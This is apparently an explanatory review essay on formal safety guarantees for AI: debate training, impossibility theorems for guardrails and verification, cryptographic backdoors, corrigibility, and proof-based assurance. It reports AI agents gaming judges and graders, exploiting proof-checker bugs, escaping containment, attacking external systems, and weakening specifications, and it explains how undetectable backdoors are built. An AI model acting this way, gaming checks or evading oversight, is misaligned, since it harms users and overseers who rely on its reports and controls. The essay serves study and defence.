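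Bob was not fully honest. Instructions to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference because his reward favoured finding fault, and he learned to quibble over the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate with long critiques that impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Their results therefore support debate with carefully chosen limits and are evidence against the idea that competition alone makes both debaters truthful.

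The critic's ability matters too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems, without training them. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the study tested only five pairs.

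It is less clear whether Bob has to keep learning. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, favouring solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy, and adding a critique prevented this. Selecting the strongest critiques didn't measurably improve the results further. But Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than none. One explanation is that Arcadia Alignment's proposer could only choose among solutions it already produced, while a proposer in real training can learn new tricks that a fixed critic misses.

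### What if the judge is wrong?

The arguments so far assume that judges are right about the small claims that reach them. If judges make a mistake consistently, debaters will tend to learn to exploit it in training, because doing so wins every time.

Lechner and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more mistakes by the debaters. In some learning problems, debaters with a perfect judge would make at most $m$ mistakes, however long they trained, but $w$ wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to $m \times w$. Suppose $m$ is 20, the judge is wrong in 100 of 10,000 debates, and the constant of proportionality is 1. The debaters could then make about 2,000 mistakes, an error rate of 20%, even though the judge is wrong only 1% of the time. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, the best methods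 would eventually bring the error rate down to about 1%. The theorem describes the worst case, in which the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most harm, so it doesn't show that random errors are this damaging.

Irving suggested a partial remedy in reply to a reader of UK AISI's agenda. The designers would assume that judges are wrong about some small fraction of questions, without knowing which. The protocol would then check whether that many errors could change the answer, and report uncertainty if so. Suppose the judges could be wrong about any three of the ten drug trials. If they find a benefit in all ten, at least seven of those benefits are real, and the conclusion stands. If they find a benefit in eight, as few as five may be real, and the protocol should report uncertainty. The designers would still have to estimate how often judges are wrong.

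Some evidence suggests that debate improves people's judgements. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped them correct their views, especially when they had been less confident. In more than 40 experiments with AI judges, the effects ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy. The AI results matter for the safety case because people can't judge millions of debates. Buhl and colleagues would train a model to imitate human judges, so the developer would also need evidence that the model revises its judgements when people would.

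Debaters may find it easier to argue for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs, but sometimes wrote more elaborate and higher-quality arguments against them. Training could teach a model to make those arguments persuasive too.

### Do errors stay rare in use?

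A model that was honest in training may behave differently when it meets new situations. Buhl and colleagues would therefore continue the debates while the agent works and retrain it at regular intervals. With a perfect training objective, only the first term of the regret bound given earlier remains:

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T}).$$

As before, $T$ is the number of decisions, $k$ is the number of decisions between retrainings, and $\rho$ is the largest loss a single decision can cause. This $\rho$ is unrelated to stability. The $O$ means the formula omits a constant factor.

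Suppose the worst decision wastes one hour of computing and the developer retrains the agent after every 100 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the bound on the total loss after 10,000 decisions is 10,000 hours, or one hour per decision. This is uninformative because no decision can waste more than an hour. After a million decisions, the bound is 100,000 hours, or six minutes per decision. With $\rho$ and $k$ fixed, making $T$ 100 times larger makes the bound on the total loss 10 times larger and the bound per decision 10 times smaller.

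A setting is *low-stakes* if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake, so the agent can't do serious damage before the next retraining. If one decision could release a dangerous program, $\rho$ would be enormous, and retraining afterwards would be too late.

### Can the setting tolerate the errors?

Buhl and colleagues try to create a low-stakes setting by restricting the agent. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on tasks that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

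The repeated checks are not independent, though. The same model argues before the same kind of judge each time, so a flaw that gets past one check may well get past them all.

The agent could do harm by sabotaging the research, hiding malicious code in its output or escaping. Limiting the number of errors helps against sabotage only if sabotage takes many bad actions, and it may take fewer as retraining makes the agent more capable. Whether the agent can escape depends on the datacentre's security, which a developer can't take for granted now that OpenAI's agents have escaped.

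Honest answers may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules and argue honestly but still disclose information in the transcript that they shouldn't.

For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes any of them. The agent could then propose many actions and discard those that fail the debate. The developer would still rely on the judge, however, and a single error could be enough for a disaster.

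## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

The guarantees for gatekeepers, predictors and debates each cover one kind of design. A guarantee for every AI system would need a procedure that can correctly tell whether any given program is safe. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no such procedure exists. In 2026 several papers applied this result to guardrails and self-improving systems, and some news outlets concluded that safe AI is impossible.

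### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program $M$ and input $w$, whether $M$ ever stops when run on $w$. Suppose someone had a checker that could decide whether any program ever deletes a file. To find out whether $M$ stops on $w$, they could write a new program $Q$ with two steps:

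1. Run $M$ on $w$ inside a simulation that can't touch any real files.
2. If $M$ stops, delete a file.

$Q$ deletes a file exactly when $M$ stops on $w$. The checker's answer for $Q$ would therefore solve Turing's problem, so the checker can't exist. The same argument works with any other harmful act in step 2.

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly judges the safety of every program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe. If $M$ is an obvious endless loop, a one-line proof shows that $Q$ never deletes anything. A programmer can also write a program together with its proof, as the developers of the seL4 kernel did. A gatekeeper that runs only programs with valid safety proofs will never run an unsafe one, but it will reject some safe ones.

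Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out this trade-off in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* for guards that read a language model's outputs. If the model can produce any string of text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. If no algorithm can, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

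This limit may matter little in practice. A finite list of outputs covers 99% of use, so a guard exists that passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else. It wrongly blocks less than 1% of what the model produces. However, the theorem means that no single algorithm can construct such a guard for every list.

It may also be easier to stop an action than to predict it. No guard can determine from the code of every program whether it will delete a file, but an operating system can refuse a program's delete command. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind can be exact if it can observe and stop every action. Such a monitor doesn't help when the harm comes from what someone does after reading a program's output.

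### Can some prompt defeat any guardrails?

According to a June 2026 announcement from NIST, its scientist Apostol Vassilev proved a more sweeping claim, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. This is false if it is meant to cover every policy. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing a word from a fixed list enforces its policy perfectly, even though infinitely many prompts contain those words. The claim is plausible only for policies about meaning, such as "give no help with making a bomb".

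The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement that every program that outputs a forbidden prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, but only finitely many programs are $n$ bits or shorter, so the statement is true for some forbidden prompts.

Suppose a reliable checker could verify a proof of this statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a prompt $x$ with a valid proof, and output $x$. This program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down, or 20 bits for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the fixed code is much shorter than a million bits, the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits and outputs $x$, which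 contradicts the statement. So for large $n$ the checker can never verify such a proof.

This shows that the checker can't verify some true statements about forbidden prompts. But these statements are about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. A guardrail can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. The search in the proof even requires that a program can recognise forbidden prompts, because it goes through them one at a time.

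Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to some length. Such a model has a finite number of possible prompts, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, although nobody could write it down.

It is still sensible to follow Vassilev's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails, and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The better evidence for this advice comes from a large public competition, cited by Vassilev, in which most individual prompt attacks failed but attackers who kept trying eventually got nearly every AI agent to break its rules.

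### Rulebooks for programs

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves the claim in its title. A gatekeeper looks up each program an AI assistant writes in two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Each rulebook may cover infinitely many programs, but every verdict must come with a certificate that a computer can check in finite time. The table shows which verdicts a rulebook can give to every program that deserves them.

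| Rule | Certify every violation? | Certify every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program can reveal a forbidden action but can't rule one out. A breach of secrecy is harder to detect because it involves comparing two runs, and if one has published a number and the other hasn't, the second may just be slower.

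One safe program that the rulebook fails to certify searches for a certificate of its own safety and deletes a file if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the program never deletes anything. Pérez-Acle shows that this program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates, so a longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem.

Some safe programs are hard to certify for ordinary mathematical reasons. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Proving this program safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742.

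A time limit makes the question decidable, since the gatekeeper can run each program in a sandbox for the permitted $T$ steps. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so if the checker finishes well before the limit, its answer for that program will be wrong.

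The theorem assumes that programs can carry out any computation without a time limit, that the rule concerns behaviour, and that all evidence is machine-checkable. In practice, systems that screen programs avoid the theorem's limit by accepting a trade-off. For example, the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits only the extension programs it can prove safe and rejects some harmless ones.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs with between 4 and 24 instructions. Among those whose behaviour could be determined, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but a 128-step test missed none. The difficulty thus comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker. A capable AI system might write such programs, but a gatekeeper that requires proofs would reject them.

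### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers both fixed systems and systems that rewrite themselves. For fixed systems that accept unlimited inputs, the main result is Rice's theorem. For finite machines, the paper uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide every safety claim about all possible finite machines at once. An exhaustive search can still settle a claim about one finite machine, which is the guarantee a developer needs, but the search may take far too long.

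To model self-modification, let $\Phi$ be a rule that turns each program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether $\Phi$ preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe. The proof treats this preservation as a property of the program's behaviour and applies Rice's theorem to it.

This requires that the next version's behaviour depend only on the present version's behaviour, not on its code. That is a strong assumption, because two systems that behave identically today may have different code or weights and so change in different ways. The update rule must also turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a program that never produces anything must count as unsafe and remain so after the update. This last condition fits a safety requirement such as "always answer" better than one such as "never delete a file", though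 a similar argument covers the latter.

The theorem shows that no algorithm can determine, for every possible starting program, whether the system will stay safe. Some systems that keep changing can still be proven safe. For example, an assistant might write itself a new greeting every day but be unable to alter the code that handles files. If the first version deletes nothing, a short proof covers every future version, because no update touches the relevant code. So the paper's conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe doesn't follow from the theorem.

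Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can pass a verifier's checks at every stage and still behave badly on inputs the verifier doesn't examine. This applies to verifiers that, like tests, only observe outputs on a finite set of inputs. A verifier that analyses the system itself can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the interval bounds on a small neural network did.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if a self-improving system's proposed changes can depend on the check they must pass, no check that always gives a verdict can accept exactly the right changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) allows the check to make errors. Small risks add up over many changes, so the risk per change has to shrink to keep the total limited. For example, a risk of $0.01/n^2$ for the $n$th change adds up to about 1.6%. The paper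 proves limits on how well a classifier can meet a schedule like this while still accepting useful changes. It also has constructive results, so it doesn't conclude that safe self-improvement is impossible.

### What press reports got wrong

RBC-Ukraine reported that mathematics makes it impossible to guarantee that an AI system is safe, citing research in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* that appears to be Rice's 1953 paper. ARIA, LawZero and Resolution are all funding or pursuing work on safety proofs, contrary to RBC-Ukraine's claim that scientists have given up on proving safety and now rely only on limited tests.

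Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but programmers routinely write programs that provably stop. OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* argues that Turing's result can easily be turned into a proof that alignment is impossible. The same reasoning would imply that no one can write a program that stops.

Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeats Vassilev's claim as a mathematical fact. It doesn't mention that the unprovable statements in the proof are about compression.

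### The cost of aligning to many values

Even where a guarantee is possible, it may be too expensive. In work for the AAAI conference of January 2026, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University proved lower bounds on the cost of alignment. In Nayebi's model, $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until they agree on $M$ values to within $\varepsilon$, with high probability. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to

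$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon),$$

even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

This bound is manageable on its own. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the bound for 1,000 values, one person, one AI system and an $\varepsilon$ of one in 1,000 is about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. It becomes a serious obstacle when every situation needs its own value. Fifty yes-or-no facts distinguish about $10^{15}$ situations, which raises the bound to about 5.6 million gigabytes.

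Agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling need much more computation. If rare events matter, the number of computations can grow in proportion to $MNe^D$, where $D$ is the number of situations. With only 100 situations, $e^D$ is about $3 \times 10^{43}$. Nayebi infers that every reward function for a large and varied environment can be exploited in some situation, and suggests aligning systems to a small set of values and concentrating testing on the most dangerous situations.

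These bounds describe the worst case, in which knowing some values doesn't help anyone predict the others. Real human values have patterns, and a language model may learn many of these patterns from its training text. Nayebi replies that this only changes when the developer has to gather the information. But text is an easy source of information, and 30 trillion tokens contain very roughly $10^{15}$ bits, far more than anyone could collect by asking people questions. So the bounds rule out a method that works for every conceivable set of values, but they don't show that human values are impractical to learn.

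### Backdoors that nobody can find

Someone can also tamper with a model in a way that testing is very unlikely to reveal. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed how a dishonest contractor could train a classifier with a *backdoor*, a secret way to change its answers. Suppose a bank hires the contractor to build a model that approves loans. The contractor adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the least significant digits of the numbers in an application. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Only the contractor has the key to produce such signatures, so testers who can only submit applications have practically no chance of finding one that triggers the backdoor.

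Someone who can read the model's code might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor for certain simple networks that stays hidden even from people who can see all the weights and the training data. The first layer of these networks is made of random numbers. The contractor draws them from a secretly skewed distribution that no efficient test can tell from the correct one, then trains the rest of the network honestly.

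This limits what an efficient verifier can prove. Suppose a verifier could show that small changes to an input never affect the answer of an honest network of this type. It couldn't show the same for a network with a backdoor, because the claim would be false. Its success or failure would then reveal whether a network has a backdoor, which is supposed to be impossible. An efficient verifier must therefore usually fail on the honest network too, even if that network is robust.

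These results depend on unproved assumptions. The signature method assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. One version of the hidden-weights method assumes that continuous learning with errors is a hard problem, which follows from the assumed hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, but this doesn't refute either assumption or provide an efficient attack on them. Amer and colleagues cite a related result by Ball and colleagues, also under cryptographic assumptions, that a perfect filter for a model can exist even when no efficient one does.

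A developer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other researchers showed how in 2024, for tasks whose correct answers have a simple mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer to input $x$ is $3x$, with all arithmetic done modulo 101 (keeping only the remainder after division by 101), and a backdoor makes the model wrong at $x = 7$. Instead of asking about 7, the user picks a random number $r$, asks about $7 + r$ and $r$, and subtracts:

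$$3(7 + r) - 3r = 21.$$

With $r = 40$, the model outputs 40 for input 47 and 19 for input 40, and the difference is the correct answer, 21. Each input on its own is random, so an attacker who chose 7 can't control what the model receives. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating it with new random numbers makes an error less likely.

The method works without access to the weights, however well the backdoor is hidden. But the correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another suitable kind of function. Nobody knows a similar way to combine a chatbot's answers to random questions into a reliable answer to the original question.

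### An agent that accepts correction

*Corrigibility*, an AI system's acceptance of correction and shutdown, is hard to guarantee with a single reward. If an agent earns 10 points for leaving its off switch alone and 1 point per task, it earns more by disabling the switch whenever that lets it complete more than 10 extra tasks.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five aims in strict order of priority: defer to people, preserve their access to the off switch, tell the truth, have little impact on the world, and do the task. The task reward has a maximum, and the weights on the aims are far enough apart that no gain on a lower aim can make up for a loss on a higher one.

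Nayebi proves that the best policy for this objective is exactly corrigible in one round of an "off-switch game". In this game, the agent can act at once or wait for a person who may switch it off, and each may know things the other doesn't. Another theorem covers many rounds and any new agents the agent creates. If each aim is learned with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ and the agent's planning falls short of the best by $\varepsilon$, the theorem bounds the probability of violating any of the safety aims, and this bound worsens linearly rather than exponentially.

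A simplified case shows how a limit on learning error becomes a limit on failure. Suppose the agent compares two actions, and the corrigible one is better by at least $g$. To choose wrongly, the agent must misjudge at least one of them by $g/2$ or more. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most $4\varepsilon/g^2$ for each action, so

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \frac{8\varepsilon}{g^2}.$$

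With $g = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.08% per decision. Over 1,000 decisions it rises to 80%, so a long deployment would need a much smaller error $\varepsilon$ or a larger gap $g$. The calculation also assumes that the agent meets the same kinds of situations as those in which $\varepsilon$ was measured, and an attacker could prevent that.

An attacker might also alter the agent itself. Nayebi proves, by another reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide for every altered agent whether it will ever stop being corrigible. However, a randomised algorithm can efficiently certify safety over a limited number of steps. Developers could repeat such audits regularly, though each would cover only a short period.

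The theorems apply to an agent that has these aims, but training may not produce one. Corrigibility also doesn't explicitly forbid harming people. When a reader suggested adding a rule against killing everyone, Nayebi replied that the low-impact aim could include it, because killing people removes many future options. How well this would protect people depends on how well impact is measured.

### Systems that always halt

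*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests avoiding Rice's theorem by building only systems that are certain to stop. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations per pass, so each pass always stops. An agent that calls the network in a loop may run forever, but a limit on the number of steps prevents this.

If a system always stops, its safety is decidable, but it may still be unsafe, since a program that deletes every file also stops. If a network's input is $L$ bits long, one could in principle check all $2^L$ inputs, though for most networks that would take far too long. Melo and colleagues mention $2^{80}$ steps as a running-time limit that might be tractable. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second would need two weeks to run one program for that many steps, and by Pérez-Acle's theorem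 no checker that is always right could be much faster on every program.

A less demanding option is to check each output as it appears. A "judge" program tests whether the output is acceptable, and the system replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. Every output then passes this test, whatever the network does. The developer still has to write a judge that detects harm, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty.

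They also propose building systems from components that developers have already proved safe, combined only in ways that preserve the proof. Suppose several components recommend a drug dose, and each provably never recommends more than 5 milligrams. Taking the smallest or the average of their recommendations keeps the dose within the limit, but adding them up may not. Developers could combine any number of components in the permitted ways without proving the limit again. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear whether anyone could build a highly capable system this way.

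## What separates a theorem from a deployed system?

The impossibility theorems leave developers free to prove that one particular system is safe. Such a proof is about a mathematical description of the system, but people use software that runs on real machines. According to Kang and Kim, an accepted proof makes the deployed system safe only if four conditions hold:

1. The program that checked the proof accepts only valid proofs.
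2. The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent, meaning that it never proves two contradictory statements.
3. The definitions capture what people mean by safety.
4. The description matches the system that is actually running.

Their title, *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, uses logicians' names for two kinds of statement. Let $w$ specify an input and a number of steps, and let $R(a,w)$ hold if program $a$ leaks data when it runs on that input for that many steps. A computer can always settle $R(a,w)$ by running the program. The two kinds of statement are

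$$\Sigma_1:\ \exists w\,R(a,w) \qquad\qquad \Pi_1:\ \forall w\,\neg R(a,w).$$

"Some attack works" is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, and one working attack proves it. Its negation, "no attack works", is $\Pi_1$, and failed attacks can't prove it unless they cover every case. "This theorem has a proof" is also $\Sigma_1$, since one valid proof is enough to establish it.

Kang and Kim use this difference to compare two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents proposed attacks on Hugging Face and tried them until some worked. In October, the company released about 720 mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, by a model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. Both systems generated candidates and kept the ones that passed a check. Mathematicians lose only computing time when a search for a proof fails, but defenders tend to treat a system as safe when a search for attacks on it fails.

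A better search doesn't remove this difference. Kang and Kim prove that a program that stops looking for exploits after a limited number of attempts will miss infinitely many unsafe programs, however good its guesses are. A developer can search for a proof of safety instead, but the value of that proof depends on the four conditions.

### Can the proof checker be wrong?

Lean has a small program, its kernel, that checks every step of a proof. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed four bugs that could have let it accept invalid proofs, all of which AI systems had helped find. An OpenAI agent exploited one of them in two ways to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method would have produced a certificate of safety for an unsafe program. OpenAI used a corrected version of Lean for its October manuscripts.

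A mathematician is unlikely to run into such a bug by accident. But rewarding an AI prover for accepted proofs during training gives it a reason to look for one, especially if the claim is false and so has no valid proof. Kang and Kim note that the agents' first target in July was the program that graded them.

Developers can make this harder by checking each proof again with an independently written checker, so that a false proof would have to exploit bugs in both. They also have to stop the prover from changing what it has to prove. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can write verified software, copies only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh project. It also rejects proofs that rely on unapproved axioms and checks for tricks that make the program in the proof differ from the one that runs.

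### What if an assumption turns out to be false?

When a consistent theory that can do basic arithmetic proves that a program never takes a certain action, such as deleting a protected file, the claim is true. Suppose the theory proved this but some run deleted a protected file at step 500. The theory could also prove that this run deletes the file, by working through the 500 steps, so it would be inconsistent.

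Kurt Gödel showed that no such theory can prove its own consistency. This is a small worry compared with the others, because every proof in the theory relies on the assumption that the theory is consistent, and logicians have studied that assumption for a century. Assumptions added for a particular theorem are less secure.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of these. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it around 25 years ago, and according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), hundreds of studies in computer science and biology rely on it.

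In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by one of their AI models. OpenAI's model found its algorithm on 16 October and checked the proof in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that the Lean-checked statement gives a slightly weaker time bound than the written paper. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the Lean proof doesn't cover the paper's stronger one.

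Suppose a designer had proved that if the hypothesis holds, no attacker can efficiently find a prompt that gets past a certain filter. Now that the hypothesis has been disproved, the theorem is still true but no longer gives anyone a reason to trust the filter. The filter may still be secure, but the designer needs another argument for that. It would be worse if the designer had added the hypothesis to the theory as an axiom. Anyone could then prove both the hypothesis and its negation in that theory, and so could prove any filter safe.

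Auditors can catch added axioms automatically. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate a verified compiler (a program that turns source code into processor instructions) into Lean. They checked 75,348 definitions and theorems and found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. This kind of check doesn't show whether a theorem's conditions are true.

The refutation doesn't necessarily give attackers a practical method either. An algorithm that takes $2^{50n/\log_2 n}$ steps would be enough to refute the hypothesis, but it would be faster than one that takes $2^{n/2}$ steps only if $\log_2 n$ exceeded 100, which requires more than $10^{30}$ variables. Impagliazzo expected that almost no one outside his field would see immediate consequences. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, thought the refutation might lead to much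 more efficient computing in many areas.

A safety case that cited ten theorems based on the hypothesis would have lost the support of all ten on the same day. Developers can't prevent this, but if they record the assumptions behind each theorem, they will know which conclusions to withdraw.

### Are the definitions right?

One specification in *Vero*, for a program that keeps bank accounts, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. A program that erased every other account whenever it opened a new one would satisfy this specification. Somebody has to think of the other specifications needed to rule that out.

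Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the reference program violates it. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method can detect specifications that contradict themselves or the program, but not ones that are merely too weak.

Wang and colleagues found a more drastic failure. Their agents translated the compiler's definitions and theorems first and left most of the proofs for later. Other agents compared the translation with the original and found that 1,091 theorem statements had become "True", which anyone can prove in one step. The software had built without errors, and without the comparison Lean would have accepted 1,091 proofs that established nothing about the compiler.

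A definition may also leave part of the judgement to another system. In a travel contract from *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an AI agent booking for a family may choose only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a language model that both parties chose in advance. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission, it can't prove that the hotel qualifies, so the booking fails. But if flattering photographs led the model to rate a bad hotel 8, the agent could give a valid proof and book that hotel for the family.

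An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) had agents write faster versions of programs and prove each one equivalent to the original. This gives the agent an exact target, and nobody has to describe in logic what the program is for. But the new version will reproduce any mistakes that the proof treats as part of the old program's behaviour. A new AI system usually has no trusted older system to match.

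### What did the seL4 proof cover?

seL4 is the core of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices other programs can use. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what an abstract specification allows. They assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly.

The hardware assumption later turned out to be false for many processors. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the operating system. The proof about the C code was still valid, but keeping that memory secret on an affected processor required further precautions.

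A second proof can sometimes replace an assumption of the first. CompCert, the compiler that the agents translated into Lean, comes with a theorem that the assembly code it produces behaves only in ways the source program allows. The theorem assumes that the source program never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Once the program does, the theorem no longer limits what happens from that point on. And if the source program deletes the wrong files, correctly compiled assembly code will delete them too.

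The theorem also covers only part of compilation. That part begins after other software has worked out the structure of the C code, and it ends before further software turns the assembly code into a file that a processor can run. Nobody has verified those other programs, so a bug in one of them could change the final program without contradicting the theorem. Engineers could also prove facts about those programs and about the processor's design, but no proof can establish that a factory made a particular chip according to its design.

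The fourth condition is harder to meet for AI systems because they interact with so much that their designers didn't describe. An operating system's core has a short list of permitted operations, but an agent with internet access can affect people, companies and other software. The dispute over world models is largely about whether anyone can describe those effects well enough.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs?

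The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years of work, spread over five years. One expert directing AI agents translated a later, much larger version in about six weeks. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the list. Of the expert's 1,071 messages to them, 88.8% were about organising the work and only three gave technical direction. The agents had an advantage over the original team because they could read its definitions and proofs.

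The compiler also became easier to improve. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours with each version and asked it to make compiled programs run faster without breaking the correctness theorem. On 29 small programs, running time fell by 11.7% with the Lean version and by 2.3% with the original, both measured against the original compiler. Each version got only one attempt, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to Lean.

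Building verified software from scratch is harder. In August 2026, Ye and colleagues gave agents 43 software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. The agents did worst where a property depended on many parts of a project, because they tended to work on each specification separately instead of building the library of shared results they needed. They sometimes made their task easier by writing simpler code that met the same specifications. This is sensible, but it means the agent decides everything the specifications leave open.

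People still do much of the work on definitions. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The human author chose the questions and checked the main definitions and statements in Lean. Wang and colleagues also had AI reviewers compare their translation with the original and tested the translation on more than 18,000 programs, but they have not proved that the two versions match.

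Making proofs easier to produce helps only so far, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the checker is wrong with probability 0.01%, the theory is inconsistent with probability 0.0001%, the definitions miss something important with probability 5%, and the description fails to match the system with probability 10%. The chance of at least one of these failures is at most their sum, about 15%. A perfect checker would lower that bound by only 0.01 percentage points, while halving the chance of a bad description would lower it by five points.

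AI can still help with the larger terms. If proofs are easy to produce, a developer can try many definitions, see what follows from each and throw out those with absurd consequences. But someone has to recognise the absurd consequences and notice what is missing.

### Can AI systems judge what is worth proving?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related kind of judgement. They asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. AI models then picked the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

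Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. A model that guessed would get 55 or more of the 92 pairs right about 4% of the time, and if ten models guessed independently, at least one would do that well about a third of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so strength on those tests had not brought an obvious improvement in this kind of judgement.

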